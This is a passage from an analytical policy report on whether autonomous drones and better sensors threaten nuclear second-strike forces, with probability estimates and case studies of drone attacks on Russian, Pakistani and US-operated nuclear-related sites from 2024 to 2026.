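| 30 | 1,960 km² | 59 |
| 60 | 7,850 km² | 236 |

These figures assume that the launcher stops when the search begins. If it keeps driving during the ten-minute sweep, drones that arrive after 20 minutes must search the area it could reach in 30 minutes, which takes 59 drones. An attacker who had lost track of 100 launchers would need about 5,900.

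The area the drones must search grows with the square of the delay after a sighting, so passing the sighting on quickly helps the attacker more than buying extra drones. Cutting the delay from 20 minutes to 5 reduces the number of drones needed by a factor of about 16. Ideally, the attacker would never lose sight of the launchers and could then follow each one with a single drone, with others to relieve it. Those drones would have to circle over defended territory, perhaps for weeks, without the enemy shooting them down.

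The circle overstates the area to be searched, because a heavy launcher needs a road or firm ground. If the launcher could use only a fifth of the area, five or six drones might be enough for the 20-minute case. The calculation also assumes that a drone recognises every launcher it passes and never mistakes anything else for one. If the software mistakes one lorry in every 50 km² for a launcher, a sweep of 870 km² produces about 17 false detections and at most one real one.

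Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even an accurate sighting goes out of date. Someone has to send the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. If that takes ten minutes, the launcher may be 8 km from where it was seen. A conventional missile aimed at the old position would miss, unless it received new directions in flight or could search for the launcher itself.

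An attacker prepared to use nuclear weapons doesn't need such precision. Suppose a nuclear warhead disables any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 km². Covering the 220 km² that a launcher can reach in ten minutes would take at least eight warheads, and covering the area it can reach in 20 minutes would take at least 31. A state with thousands of warheads could use eight against each of a few dozen launchers. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously if China took simple countermeasures. He still thought that the size of the American arsenal made the missiles' survival in a nuclear attack uncertain.

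Horowitz thinks these difficulties would make an attacker hesitate, except possibly before a surprise attack, when the defender is not actively hiding its launchers. But a government has the least reason to attack outside a crisis, and by the time a crisis gives it a reason, the launchers have probably left their bases.

### Destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average 5 survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

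0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

Five missiles could destroy five cities, so an attacker who is almost certain to face some retaliation has not escaped deterrence.

Destroying even 95% of an enemy's launchers is difficult. An attacker has to find, identify, track and hit each one, and must succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time to destroy 95% of them. If each step works 90% of the time, the attacker destroys only about 66%.

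The number of launchers matters as much as the attacker's skill. The table shows the chance that no launcher survives, again assuming that the outcomes are independent.

| Success against each launcher | 10 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The outcomes would probably not be independent, because the same software, satellites and weather would affect every attack. Suppose the system destroys 99% of launchers on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day a storm or a new kind of camouflage cuts this to 59%. The system still destroys 95% of launchers on average, leaving 5. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 33%, while on the tenth day around 41 survive.

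Correlated failure therefore makes both complete success and disaster more likely than the simple calculation suggests. An attacker who could predict when his systems would fail together would wait for a better day. He can see a storm coming, but he may not discover that the enemy has fooled his software until missiles are on their way to him. Testing won't remove this doubt, since nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's launchers. The defender's risks are also correlated if every launcher crew follows the same routine for leaving its base and choosing a hiding place, because software that learns the routine could expose them all.

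The attacker may also hope that missile defences would stop the surviving missiles. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defences stop 80% of them, each of the original 100 launchers has only a 1% chance of getting a missile through, and the chance that none gets through rises from 0.6% to 37%. A leader would still be accepting a 63% chance of losing at least one city, while relying on two systems that had never been used together in a nuclear war.

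### Listening for submarines

Missile submarines, by contrast, get little protection from numbers, because a navy may have only a few at sea. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of four boats would destroy all four about 81% of the time. The boats are safe only if the attacker's chance against each one is far lower. However, a single boat that escapes could fire many missiles.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) examines how well Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines could hide from existing and expected detection technology. Stefanick thinks they will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

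Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse that echoes off the submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

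Submarines used to be easier to find. During the Cold War, American attack submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines, and Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet boats were. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged China's Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Chinese sources now say that newer versions are quieter. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that American forces could not be highly certain of finding these boats at the start of a crisis.

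Because a submarine moves, it may enter water that the hunter has already checked. If the hunter needs time *T* to sweep the whole area once, the chance of detecting a submarine that moves at random is roughly

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

after time *t*. One full sweep gives about a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99% takes more than four times as long.

Suppose a submarine patrols 500,000 km² of sea, and a hunter moving at 10 km/h can hear it from 5 km away. The hunter sweeps 100 km² an hour, so one full sweep takes 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Fifty hunters would need 12.5 days to have a 95% chance of detecting the submarine. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, and it would need many of them elsewhere in a war.

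Uncrewed underwater vehicles could make up for the shortage of attack submarines. In the example, 500 vehicles as capable as attack submarines would reach 95% in 30 hours. But a small vehicle can't carry the long arrays of microphones that detect faint sounds. If each vehicle moves at 5 km/h and detects the target submarine only from 1 km away, 500 of them sweep no more water than the 50 attack submarines did.

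A vehicle that finds a submarine must then follow it. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not reliably its distance, so a single pursuer must manoeuvre faster than its target to locate it. Several pursuers can locate the target by comparing directions, but they have to communicate to do so. A sound signal may reveal their position, and a vehicle that surfaces to use a radio may lose its target. Batteries also limit how long the pursuit can last. The designers of Russia's Surrogat-V, a large underwater drone, advertise a range of 1,400 km, enough to follow a submarine moving at 10 km/h for about six days. Stefanick thinks covert trailing by such vehicles is unlikely to become dependable in the next decade or two.

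A hunter can save effort by waiting at a chokepoint, a narrow passage that submarines use to reach the open ocean. Horowitz gives the example of sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Miyako Strait, which Chinese submarines can use to enter the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. A Chinese study that Stefanick cites estimated that large American seabed arrays could detect a slow submarine there at a range of between 5 and 52 km when listening across a broad band of frequencies. Covering the strait would take a line of three arrays at the longest range and 25 at the shortest. Detection would also be brief, and the submarine could then disappear into the Pacific.

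Horowitz doubts that such networks are practical yet. He thinks that even searching for British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

Other sensors have not solved the problem. A magnetic sensor can detect a submarine at about 1 km, and some developers of quantum sensors claim 6 km. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 km it is 216 times weaker than at 1 km, and a decoy could imitate it more easily. Lasers on satellites can't penetrate cloud, which covers 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Satellite radar can, and it may detect the surface traces of a fast, shallow submarine, but Stefanick found no evidence that it could reliably detect a slow, deep one.

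Better software can extract more information from these sensors, but making it more sensitive also produces more false alarms. A wide search may involve millions of decisions every hour about whether a submarine is present. At one million an hour, a program that raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 decisions would still report ten non-existent submarines an hour. With enough false contacts, tracking software starts to join them into plausible paths that no submarine has taken.

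The defender can use the same technology more easily near home. China and Russia keep their missile submarines mostly in protected waters, called bastions, where they can lay cables, recharge underwater vehicles and use active sonar freely. The defenders can then search for a hunter while it searches for a missile submarine. If the hunter has a 1% chance each hour of finding the submarine, and the defenders have a 4% chance each hour of finding the hunter, the defenders will succeed first about 80% of the time. Even a submarine that is being followed can lead its pursuer past sensors on the seabed.

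This competition would deter a navy less if it were risking cheap drones instead of a nuclear-powered attack submarine and its crew. An attacker might accept losing hundreds of drones to get one good track of a submarine. That seems the best reason to expect autonomy to change submarine warfare, but the drones would have to be cheap, quiet and long-lasting, and nobody is known to have built such drones in large numbers.

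Stefanick's article belongs to a set of papers on whether new technology could remove an opponent's ability to retaliate. Glaser's introduction to the set, *The end of MAD?* (2025), describes American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation as "poor and declining". The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns, by contrast, that a large lead in AI could put second-strike forces at risk. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that a state with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could never be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

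AI is advancing quickly, so forecasts that assume underwater vehicles will remain poor at making their own decisions may soon be outdated. Forecasts based on the limits of batteries and the behaviour of sound in water are more reliable. Horowitz accepts that he would be less doubtful if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

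A government can fear that its nuclear forces are easy to destroy even when they are not. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such fears can reinforce each other. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

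A simple condition shows what hidden forces have to do with it. Let *F* be a state's loss if it strikes first, *S* its loss if the enemy strikes first, and *q* the probability that the enemy is about to strike. Peace costs nothing. Striking first looks better than waiting if

*q* > *F*/*S*

Suppose a government would lose 100 units if it were struck first. If the enemy's forces are well hidden, striking first might still mean a loss of 95, so the government would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If it believes that its drones can find most of the enemy's missiles, it might expect to lose only 40 by striking first, and a suspicion of just over 40% would be enough. The enemy can see that its rival would now strike on weaker suspicion, so it raises its own estimate of the danger and prepares to fire sooner. The rival notices these preparations and raises its estimate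 in turn.

All three quantities are beliefs, so they can be wrong. Suppose A's drones would lose track of most of B's launchers, but B thinks they would succeed because it has watched A's exercises and read its officials' boasts. A can't easily correct this mistake, because to prove that its sensors are poor it would have to reveal how they work, which would help B and every other rival hide. B also has a historical reason to distrust reassurances, since the US Navy kept quiet about how well it could follow Soviet submarines. A's leaders can also misjudge their own chances. A leader who hears "95% success" may think the plan will almost certainly work, but if 95% is the chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 could be less than 1%.

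If B has a small, exposed arsenal and A has a large, secure one, B gains little by striking first, because A would still destroy it in return. *F* and *S* are nearly equal for B, so it would have to be almost certain of an attack before it fired. B is more likely to disperse its launchers, adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate authority. These steps make an accidental launch more likely and may persuade A that B is about to attack. However, a state that is losing a conventional war has a reason to use some of its missiles early if it thinks a limited nuclear strike could stop the war and expects to lose the missiles within days.

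Such worries are best documented for China, though the evidence about its leaders' beliefs is indirect. Some Western scholars have argued that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists agree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) describes how foreign navies could use conventional forces, including uncrewed ones, to trail and attack Chinese missile submarines. In that scenario, China might feel pressure to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and its rivals might respond by hunting the submarines harder.

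That pressure can arise even without a plan to disarm China. A navy hunting Chinese attack submarines to protect its own ships may find missile submarines in the same waters, and a missile submarine's crew can't tell which kind of boat a drone was sent to find. American statements have not always been reassuring either. Stefanick quotes the head of US Pacific Command telling Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese missile submarine would give China a capability "that must be countered".

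Since then, China has enlarged its arsenal. SIPRI thinks one cause is probably concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous. Others stress prestige or a wish for nuclear superiority. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates that China will have 350 new silo launchers by the 2030s and notes that silos are a poor way to protect missiles from a first strike. It nevertheless finds that Chinese writings and forces show a consistent desire for greater survivability, and argues that recent Israeli and Ukrainian strikes (discussed in the next section) have made that goal harder to achieve.

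The build-up may have calmed some of the fear. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that leaders in Moscow and Beijing generally think the strategic balance is moving in their favour. It attributes this to their progress in adapting their forces so that they can still retaliate as American precision weapons and missile defences improve. This is an American reading of foreign leaders, and their confidence in a general trend might not last through a crisis. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that better search technology has already made Russia or China desperate.

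### Small arsenals and decoys

SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to remain relatively secure, but says smaller and less varied ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Size matters because an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a 60% chance of destroying all of 10 launchers, but almost no chance of destroying all of 100 (see the table of survival chances). Attacking even the smaller arsenal would require extensive surveillance and many weapons, which is more than most countries could manage.

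A state can respond by building more launchers or by making each one harder to destroy. To keep the chance of losing them all below 1%, it needs 90 launchers if an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, but only 21 if that chance is 80%. In this example, better hiding can replace about 70 launchers. Lieber and Press warn that negotiated arms cuts reduce the number of targets an attacker must destroy, just as sensors and weapons are improving. Cuts would be safer if the remaining weapons were easier to hide.

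Decoys are one of the cheaper ways to hide launchers. Suppose a state has 10 real launchers and 30 convincing dummies, and an attacker has 20 weapons, each with an independent 95% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker can't tell which launchers are real and aims at 20 of the 40 vehicles at random, about 5 real launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 10 is about 0.01%. An attacker who could identify the real launchers could aim two weapons at each, raising that chance to about 98%. With 40 weapons, one for each vehicle, an attacker who couldn't identify them would have about a 60% chance.

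Autonomy could make decoys less effective, because better image recognition would expose dummy launchers and cheap attack drones would make it affordable to strike both the dummies and the real ones. But the defender can also exploit the attacker's software. SIPRI notes that adversaries can manipulate machine-learning systems into making critical errors. A painted pattern or false heat source might make the software mistake a real launcher for a lorry, and the attacker would not know how many launchers it had missed this way.

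Decoys work well under water too. Stefanick thinks a looped recording of a real submarine would probably make a usable decoy, because shallow water removes many of the details that would distinguish the recording from the original. Russia's Surrogat-V is meant to imitate a submarine and leave a false trail. The defenders get another chance to find a hunter while it spends time on each false contact.

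The United States faces a similar problem with its own conventional missiles. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) argues that the survival of mobile American launchers in the region may depend on defeating Chinese surveillance. Any improvement either country makes in hiding conventional launchers could also help it hide nuclear ones.

In peacetime, a state can hide its launchers and submarines without causing much alarm by building decoys, varying routes and making its submarines quieter. Moving launchers out of their bases during a crisis protects them better, but it also looks like preparation for an attack. India usually stores its warheads separately from its missiles, so it would first have to join them. A rival might see this through its drones and correctly conclude that India was making its nuclear weapons ready to fire.

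## Conventional drone attacks on nuclear forces and warning systems

A state can hide the missile trucks and submarines it needs for nuclear war, but not its early-warning radars, which are large, fixed buildings, or its heavy bombers, which need long runways. The radars and bombers can also be useful in a conventional war, so an enemy may have reasons to attack them that are unrelated to nuclear weapons. Since 2024, drones have hit a warning radar in Russia and bombers at Russian air bases, and Iran has damaged an American-made warning radar in Qatar. None of these attacks has so far led to nuclear war, though strategists had warned for years that such attacks could.

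### How a conventional strike can look like a nuclear one

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the danger of attacks on dual-use systems, meaning satellites, radars and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear operations (Acton, 2018). *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls a strike an "incidental attack" if it is meant to weaken an enemy's conventional operations but also degrades the enemy's control over its nuclear weapons.

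Suppose state A destroys one of state B's dual-use radars so that A's conventional missiles can get through. B loses part of its nuclear warning and can't tell from the damage why A attacked. It also knows that a state planning a nuclear first strike would probably start with the same radar.

Acton describes three ways in which this could escalate. The first is crisis instability, where B fears losing its nuclear forces and feels pressure to use them first. The second is what he calls misinterpreted warning, where B takes the strike as a sign that a nuclear attack is coming, even if it is confident that its forces would survive. The third, the "damage-limitation window", applies to the United States, which plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. It needs good sensors to do this, so attacks on them might persuade American leaders to act before they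 lost the ability. Acton later added a preface explaining that he thinks such an operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. He worries that leaders might not understand this, or might be reluctant to give up the option.

Bayes' rule, which the report applied earlier to false alarms, can also be used to estimate how much a strike on a radar should raise B's fear of a nuclear first strike. Suppose that B, already fighting a conventional war, puts the chance that A is preparing a first strike at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that A would attack the radar 80% of the time if it were preparing a first strike, and 10% of the time if it had only conventional aims, since the radar helps B's air defences. The attack then multiplies the odds of a first strike by 8, and B's estimate rises to about 0.8%. If the radar has almost no conventional use, so that only 1% of purely conventional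 campaigns would include an attack on it, the estimate rises to about 7%.

A dual-use radar is therefore more likely to be attacked than a purely nuclear one, but each attack on it is weaker evidence of a first strike. Even 7% is far below the levels at which striking first looked attractive in the earlier example. A second attack on a purely nuclear radar would raise the estimate to about 86% if B treated it as independent evidence. A frightened government might do that, though it probably shouldn't, since the same cause may well explain both attacks.

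Moreover, the theory mainly predicts responses short of nuclear use. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) expect that a Russia worried about its nuclear forces would disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue threats. If the United States attacked its warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice. They think Russia might use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances. The best test of the theory is therefore whether the drone attacks have led to alerts, dispersals and threats.

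Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger of inadvertent escalation because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate. Acton and colleagues argue that this belief makes inadvertent escalation more likely. An officer who thinks that nobody would hit a nuclear radar without meaning to threaten nuclear forces will interpret any such strike as a threat to those forces.

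### What autonomy adds

Such attacks do not require autonomous weapons. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates could destroy a radar just as well, and the loss would affect nuclear forces as much. People also usually decide which bases and radars to attack, even if software guides the weapons near the target.

Autonomy makes distant targets easier to reach. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that works out its position by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. With such drones, a state without long-range missiles can threaten nuclear sites deep inside a much larger country despite jamming.

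Cheap drones also make attacks more frequent. In August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day on average and set a goal of 1,000, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones destroy Russian air defense, radar systems at Yeysk, Millerovo airfields*. If one drone in 10,000 hit something important to Russia's nuclear forces by mistake, this would happen about once a month at 300 drones a day and every ten days at 1,000. The error rate is invented, but the example shows how accidents too rare to notice in a small campaign could become routine in a large one.

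A drone that recognises targets by their appearance can't distinguish nuclear weapons from conventional ones that look the same. Acton and colleagues point out that some Chinese nuclear missiles look much like conventional ones, and that China's DF-26 reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either kind of warhead. A drone trained to find DF-26 launchers could identify every one correctly and still destroy nuclear weapons that its commander had wanted to leave alone. A human pilot relying on an image would have the same difficulty, but a person planning each strike might know from other intelligence which units have nuclear warheads.

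The victim may also have more trouble working out what the attacker intended. Someone almost certainly chose the target if a missile hits an early-warning radar, whereas an autonomous drone may have hit it while searching for an ordinary air-defence radar. The crisis could calm if the victim accepts that the strike was an accident, but an attacker who had hit the radar deliberately would also claim it was one.

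### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning site at Armavir in southern Russia. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the site's two radars. Drones also attacked a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Images showed signs of fire around the Orsk site but no damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defences.

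A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the two radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. Acton's calculations, which Liang cites, only partly support this. Because of the curvature of the earth and the height of its antennae, Armavir could help detect ballistic missiles only over a narrow area that included Crimea. Ukraine had recently begun firing American ballistic missiles at targets there, so it had some reason to attack the radar. Orsk faces Kazakhstan, western China and the Middle East and could hardly have helped Russia against Ukraine. It corresponds to the radar with almost no conventional use in the Bayesian example, so the attack on Orsk should have worried Russia more than the attack on Armavir, even though it did less damage.

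The drones' level of autonomy is not publicly known. A radar doesn't move, so Ukraine could have programmed its location into the drones before launch. In that case, they were not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition.

The Russian government said little. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, acknowledged the strikes on 25 May and speculated that the United States had known about or even directed them. On 3 June, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for failing to prevent the attacks. Neither Liang nor Acton reports any change in Russia's nuclear alert level. Russia was already holding exercises with missiles that can carry tactical nuclear weapons when Armavir was struck, according to Overt Defense's *Nuclear Tensions Simmer Following Nuclear Drills & Ukraine Radar Attack* (2024), so the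 exercises were not a response to the strike.

Acton (2024) wrote in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that the attacks had probably done little to weaken Russia's ability to detect a nuclear attack, because its warning system has some redundancy. He was more concerned that Russia might expect further strikes on other radars. Russian doctrine allows nuclear use after a conventional attack on nuclear command and control, and Acton advised taking this threat "seriously rather than literally". He considered nuclear use unlikely and thought Russia might instead raise its alert level or make more threats to deter Ukraine from attacking again.

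Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks could have signalled a coming nuclear first strike only if Russia believed that the United States was behind them. Acton is certain that Washington did not order the attacks, but he thinks that Russian leaders see Ukraine's targeting as directed from Washington and must at least have considered whether it had ordered these attacks. American officials took the danger seriously enough to complain to Ukraine.

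### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with small drones smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks near the air bases. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, the operation used 117 drones, took more than 18 months to plan and struck four bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine.

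Estimates of the damage differ, partly because some count only destroyed aircraft and others include damaged ones. Ukrainian sources said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Defence analysts at Janes confirmed that at least 22 aircraft were destroyed or heavily damaged, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (2025).

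The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons to the United States, but Russia had been using it to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack it that was unrelated to its nuclear role. The planes were also easy to find. To Vima reports that Russia and the United States often leave their heavy bombers in the open, partly because of disarmament agreements from around the end of the Cold War. This reassured rivals by letting satellites count the bombers, but it also made them easier for cheap drones to reach.

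The loss was serious for the bomber force but small for Russia's nuclear arsenal. CSIS counts about 65 bombers in the strategic nuclear force, so the seven destroyed were about 11% of them. Bombers account for 586 of an estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If those 586 were divided equally among the bombers, the seven would account for about 2% of all strategic warheads. Russia could still retaliate with its land-based missiles and submarines, and losing the planes did not force its leaders to make a quick decision.

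Spiderweb is the best-documented case of autonomy in an attack on nuclear forces, but accounts disagree about how autonomous the drones were. CSIS writes that the drones located and struck their targets independently. National Security Journal quotes the SBU as saying that the operation combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". According to dev.ua, remote operators steered the drones using video sent over the mobile phone network, despite a considerable delay. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) adds that the autopilot kept the drones on course when the signal dropped, and that the SBU reportedly used old Russian planes in museums to train the software to hit weak spots.

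These accounts are consistent if operators flew the drones while connected to them and software took over when the connection dropped. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that Ukraine said the AI found and struck targets after drones lost their signal. A drone that chose among several parked bombers without a signal may briefly have met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Nobody has published how many drones did this. In any case, people had chosen the bases, the types of aircraft and the time of the attack.

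Russia's public response was muted. Ryabkov called on the United States and Britain to stop further escalation, the foreign ministry alleged Western support, and Vladimir Putin told President Trump that he would respond. CSIS judged that the strikes met a condition for nuclear use in Russian doctrine but found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. CSIS was writing within days of the attack and could not have seen measures that Russia kept secret.

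CSIS also compares Russia's reactions to earlier attacks. When Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023, Russia issued routine statements. When Ukraine used Western missiles against conventional targets in November 2024, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. The difference suggests that Russian leaders care more about whether the West took part in an attack than about whether the target has a nuclear role. This counts against a simple version of the entanglement argument, in which hitting a target with a nuclear role is enough to cause a crisis. It is compatible with Acton's version, because only a nuclear-armed attacker could follow an attack on Russia's bombers or radars with a nuclear strike.

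### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan directly involved two nuclear-armed states. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck what it called terrorist sites there. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports around 70 deaths and notes that the two had not fired missiles so deep into each other's territory since both acquired nuclear weapons.

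It is unclear how autonomous the drones were. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) warns that unprecedented amounts of false information still obscure what happened. Both sides also fired missiles in the same few days, so the drones' effect is hard to separate from the missiles'.

The most sensitive target was Pakistan's Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which India struck at around 2:30 a.m. on 10 May, according to The Express Tribune's *Military notes of Indo-Pak conflict*. The Diplomat (2025) says the base is near the bodies that oversee Pakistan's nuclear weapons policy and suggests that the strike may have prompted the United States to step up its diplomacy. India may have wanted only to damage an air base, but Pakistan's leaders could reasonably have wondered whether India was showing that it could attack their nuclear command, or had begun to do so.

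As Pakistan retaliated, it announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) calls the retaliation and the announcement "dual signals". The Express Tribune mentions speculation about changes in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear stockpile, but nobody has confirmed any. President Trump later claimed to have stopped a nuclear war, but his government had helped to arrange the ceasefire and had an interest in making the danger sound great.

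Both governments may have felt safe going as far as they did because neither expected nuclear war. Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes the stability-instability paradox, in which states that trust nuclear deterrence to prevent full-scale war become more willing to fight limited wars. BASIC's interview-based study *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* finds that the two sides disagreed about when the crisis began and which moves escalated it. Governments that disagree on this can't be sure how close they are to each other's limits. Their doctrines differ too. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* explains that India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan aims to deter threats at every level of conflict.

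### Attacks in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran damaged a radar that served the United States. Iran claimed to have destroyed the AN/FPS-132, a large American-made ballistic missile warning radar at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) cites satellite images that confirmed damage to at least one of the radar's three arrays, and The Aviationist (2026) describes later photographs that showed the damage more clearly.

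Qatari ministries said a drone had targeted an early-warning radar during an attack that also included at least 65 ballistic missiles (War Defence News' *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* (2026)). Like the Russian radars, this one was at a fixed site, so the drone needed little autonomy to find it.

In 2018, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its nuclear warning and command systems, but there is no public sign that it raised its nuclear alert level after the strike in Qatar. Iran had a conventional reason to attack the radar, since Iranian missiles would be harder to intercept without it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The case shows that a nuclear power can lose a warning radar without treating the loss as the start of a nuclear war, at least when the attacker has no nuclear weapons.

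Ukraine continued to attack Russia's bombers. Long-range drones damaged one Tu-95 at the Engels base on 19 July and another on 28 August, probably beyond repair, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia's Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*. Russia has built no Tu-95s since 1992. Ukraine has targeted Engels since at least 2022, and Russia may now regard such raids as part of the conventional war. Each loss is small, but together they could eventually leave Russia relying more on missiles, which, unlike bombers, it can't recall after launch.

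In November, Ukraine said it had hit three MiG-31s at Savasleyka, a base from which these aircraft fly with nuclear-capable Kinzhal missiles. Cole (2026) reports in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* that Ukraine did not say what weapon it had used and Moscow did not comment. Earlier satellite images showed fake MiG-31s painted on the tarmac and tyres piled on the real ones. The fakes could lead an enemy to waste drones, but a drone that mistakes one aircraft for another might also hit a plane the attacker did not mean to target.

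### Sturdy thresholds or weak tests

These cases can support the view that nuclear thresholds are harder to cross than the theory of entanglement implies. Russia lost a warning radar and a tenth of its strategic bombers to attacks that arguably met its own published conditions for nuclear use, and it responded with complaints and conventional force. Its leaders apparently considered who had attacked and why, rather than reacting automatically to the type of target. They also had good reason for restraint, since using a nuclear weapon would have risked far more than Russia had lost.

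The attacks may also have been too mild to test the theory. The table compares the conditions that would make a strike look like the start of a nuclear attack.

| Case | Could the attacker follow up with nuclear weapons? | What the defender still had | Public nuclear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian radars, 2024 | Only if the United States was behind it | Some redundancy in its warning system | Vague threat of an "asymmetrical response" |
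| Russian bombers, 2025 | Only if the United States was behind it | Nearly all its strategic warheads | None clearly tied to the attack |
| Nur Khan air base, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Announcement of a National Command Authority meeting |
| Radar in Qatar, 2026 | No | Other American sensors | None reported |

The clearest nuclear signal came in the only case where the attacker had nuclear weapons. This is only one case, and Pakistan might have sent the signal even if India had not struck Nur Khan. But Acton's theory would predict this pattern, which makes the calm after the other attacks less reassuring. Limited strikes by non-nuclear states on nuclear-related targets do not usually seem to cause a nuclear crisis. But events since 2024 give little evidence about how Russia would react if American drones destroyed several of its warning radars in one night.

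The cases provide even less evidence about autonomy. People chose the sites for Ukraine's attacks, and Ukraine claimed Spiderweb openly, so Russia did not have to consider whether a machine had hit its bombers by mistake. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack. Drones have made these strikes cheaper and extended their reach, but so far there has been little doubt about whether the strikes were intended.

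### What four quiet cases can prove

Suppose that each such attack carries the same independent chance of leading to nuclear use. Four attacks would then pass without it as often as this:

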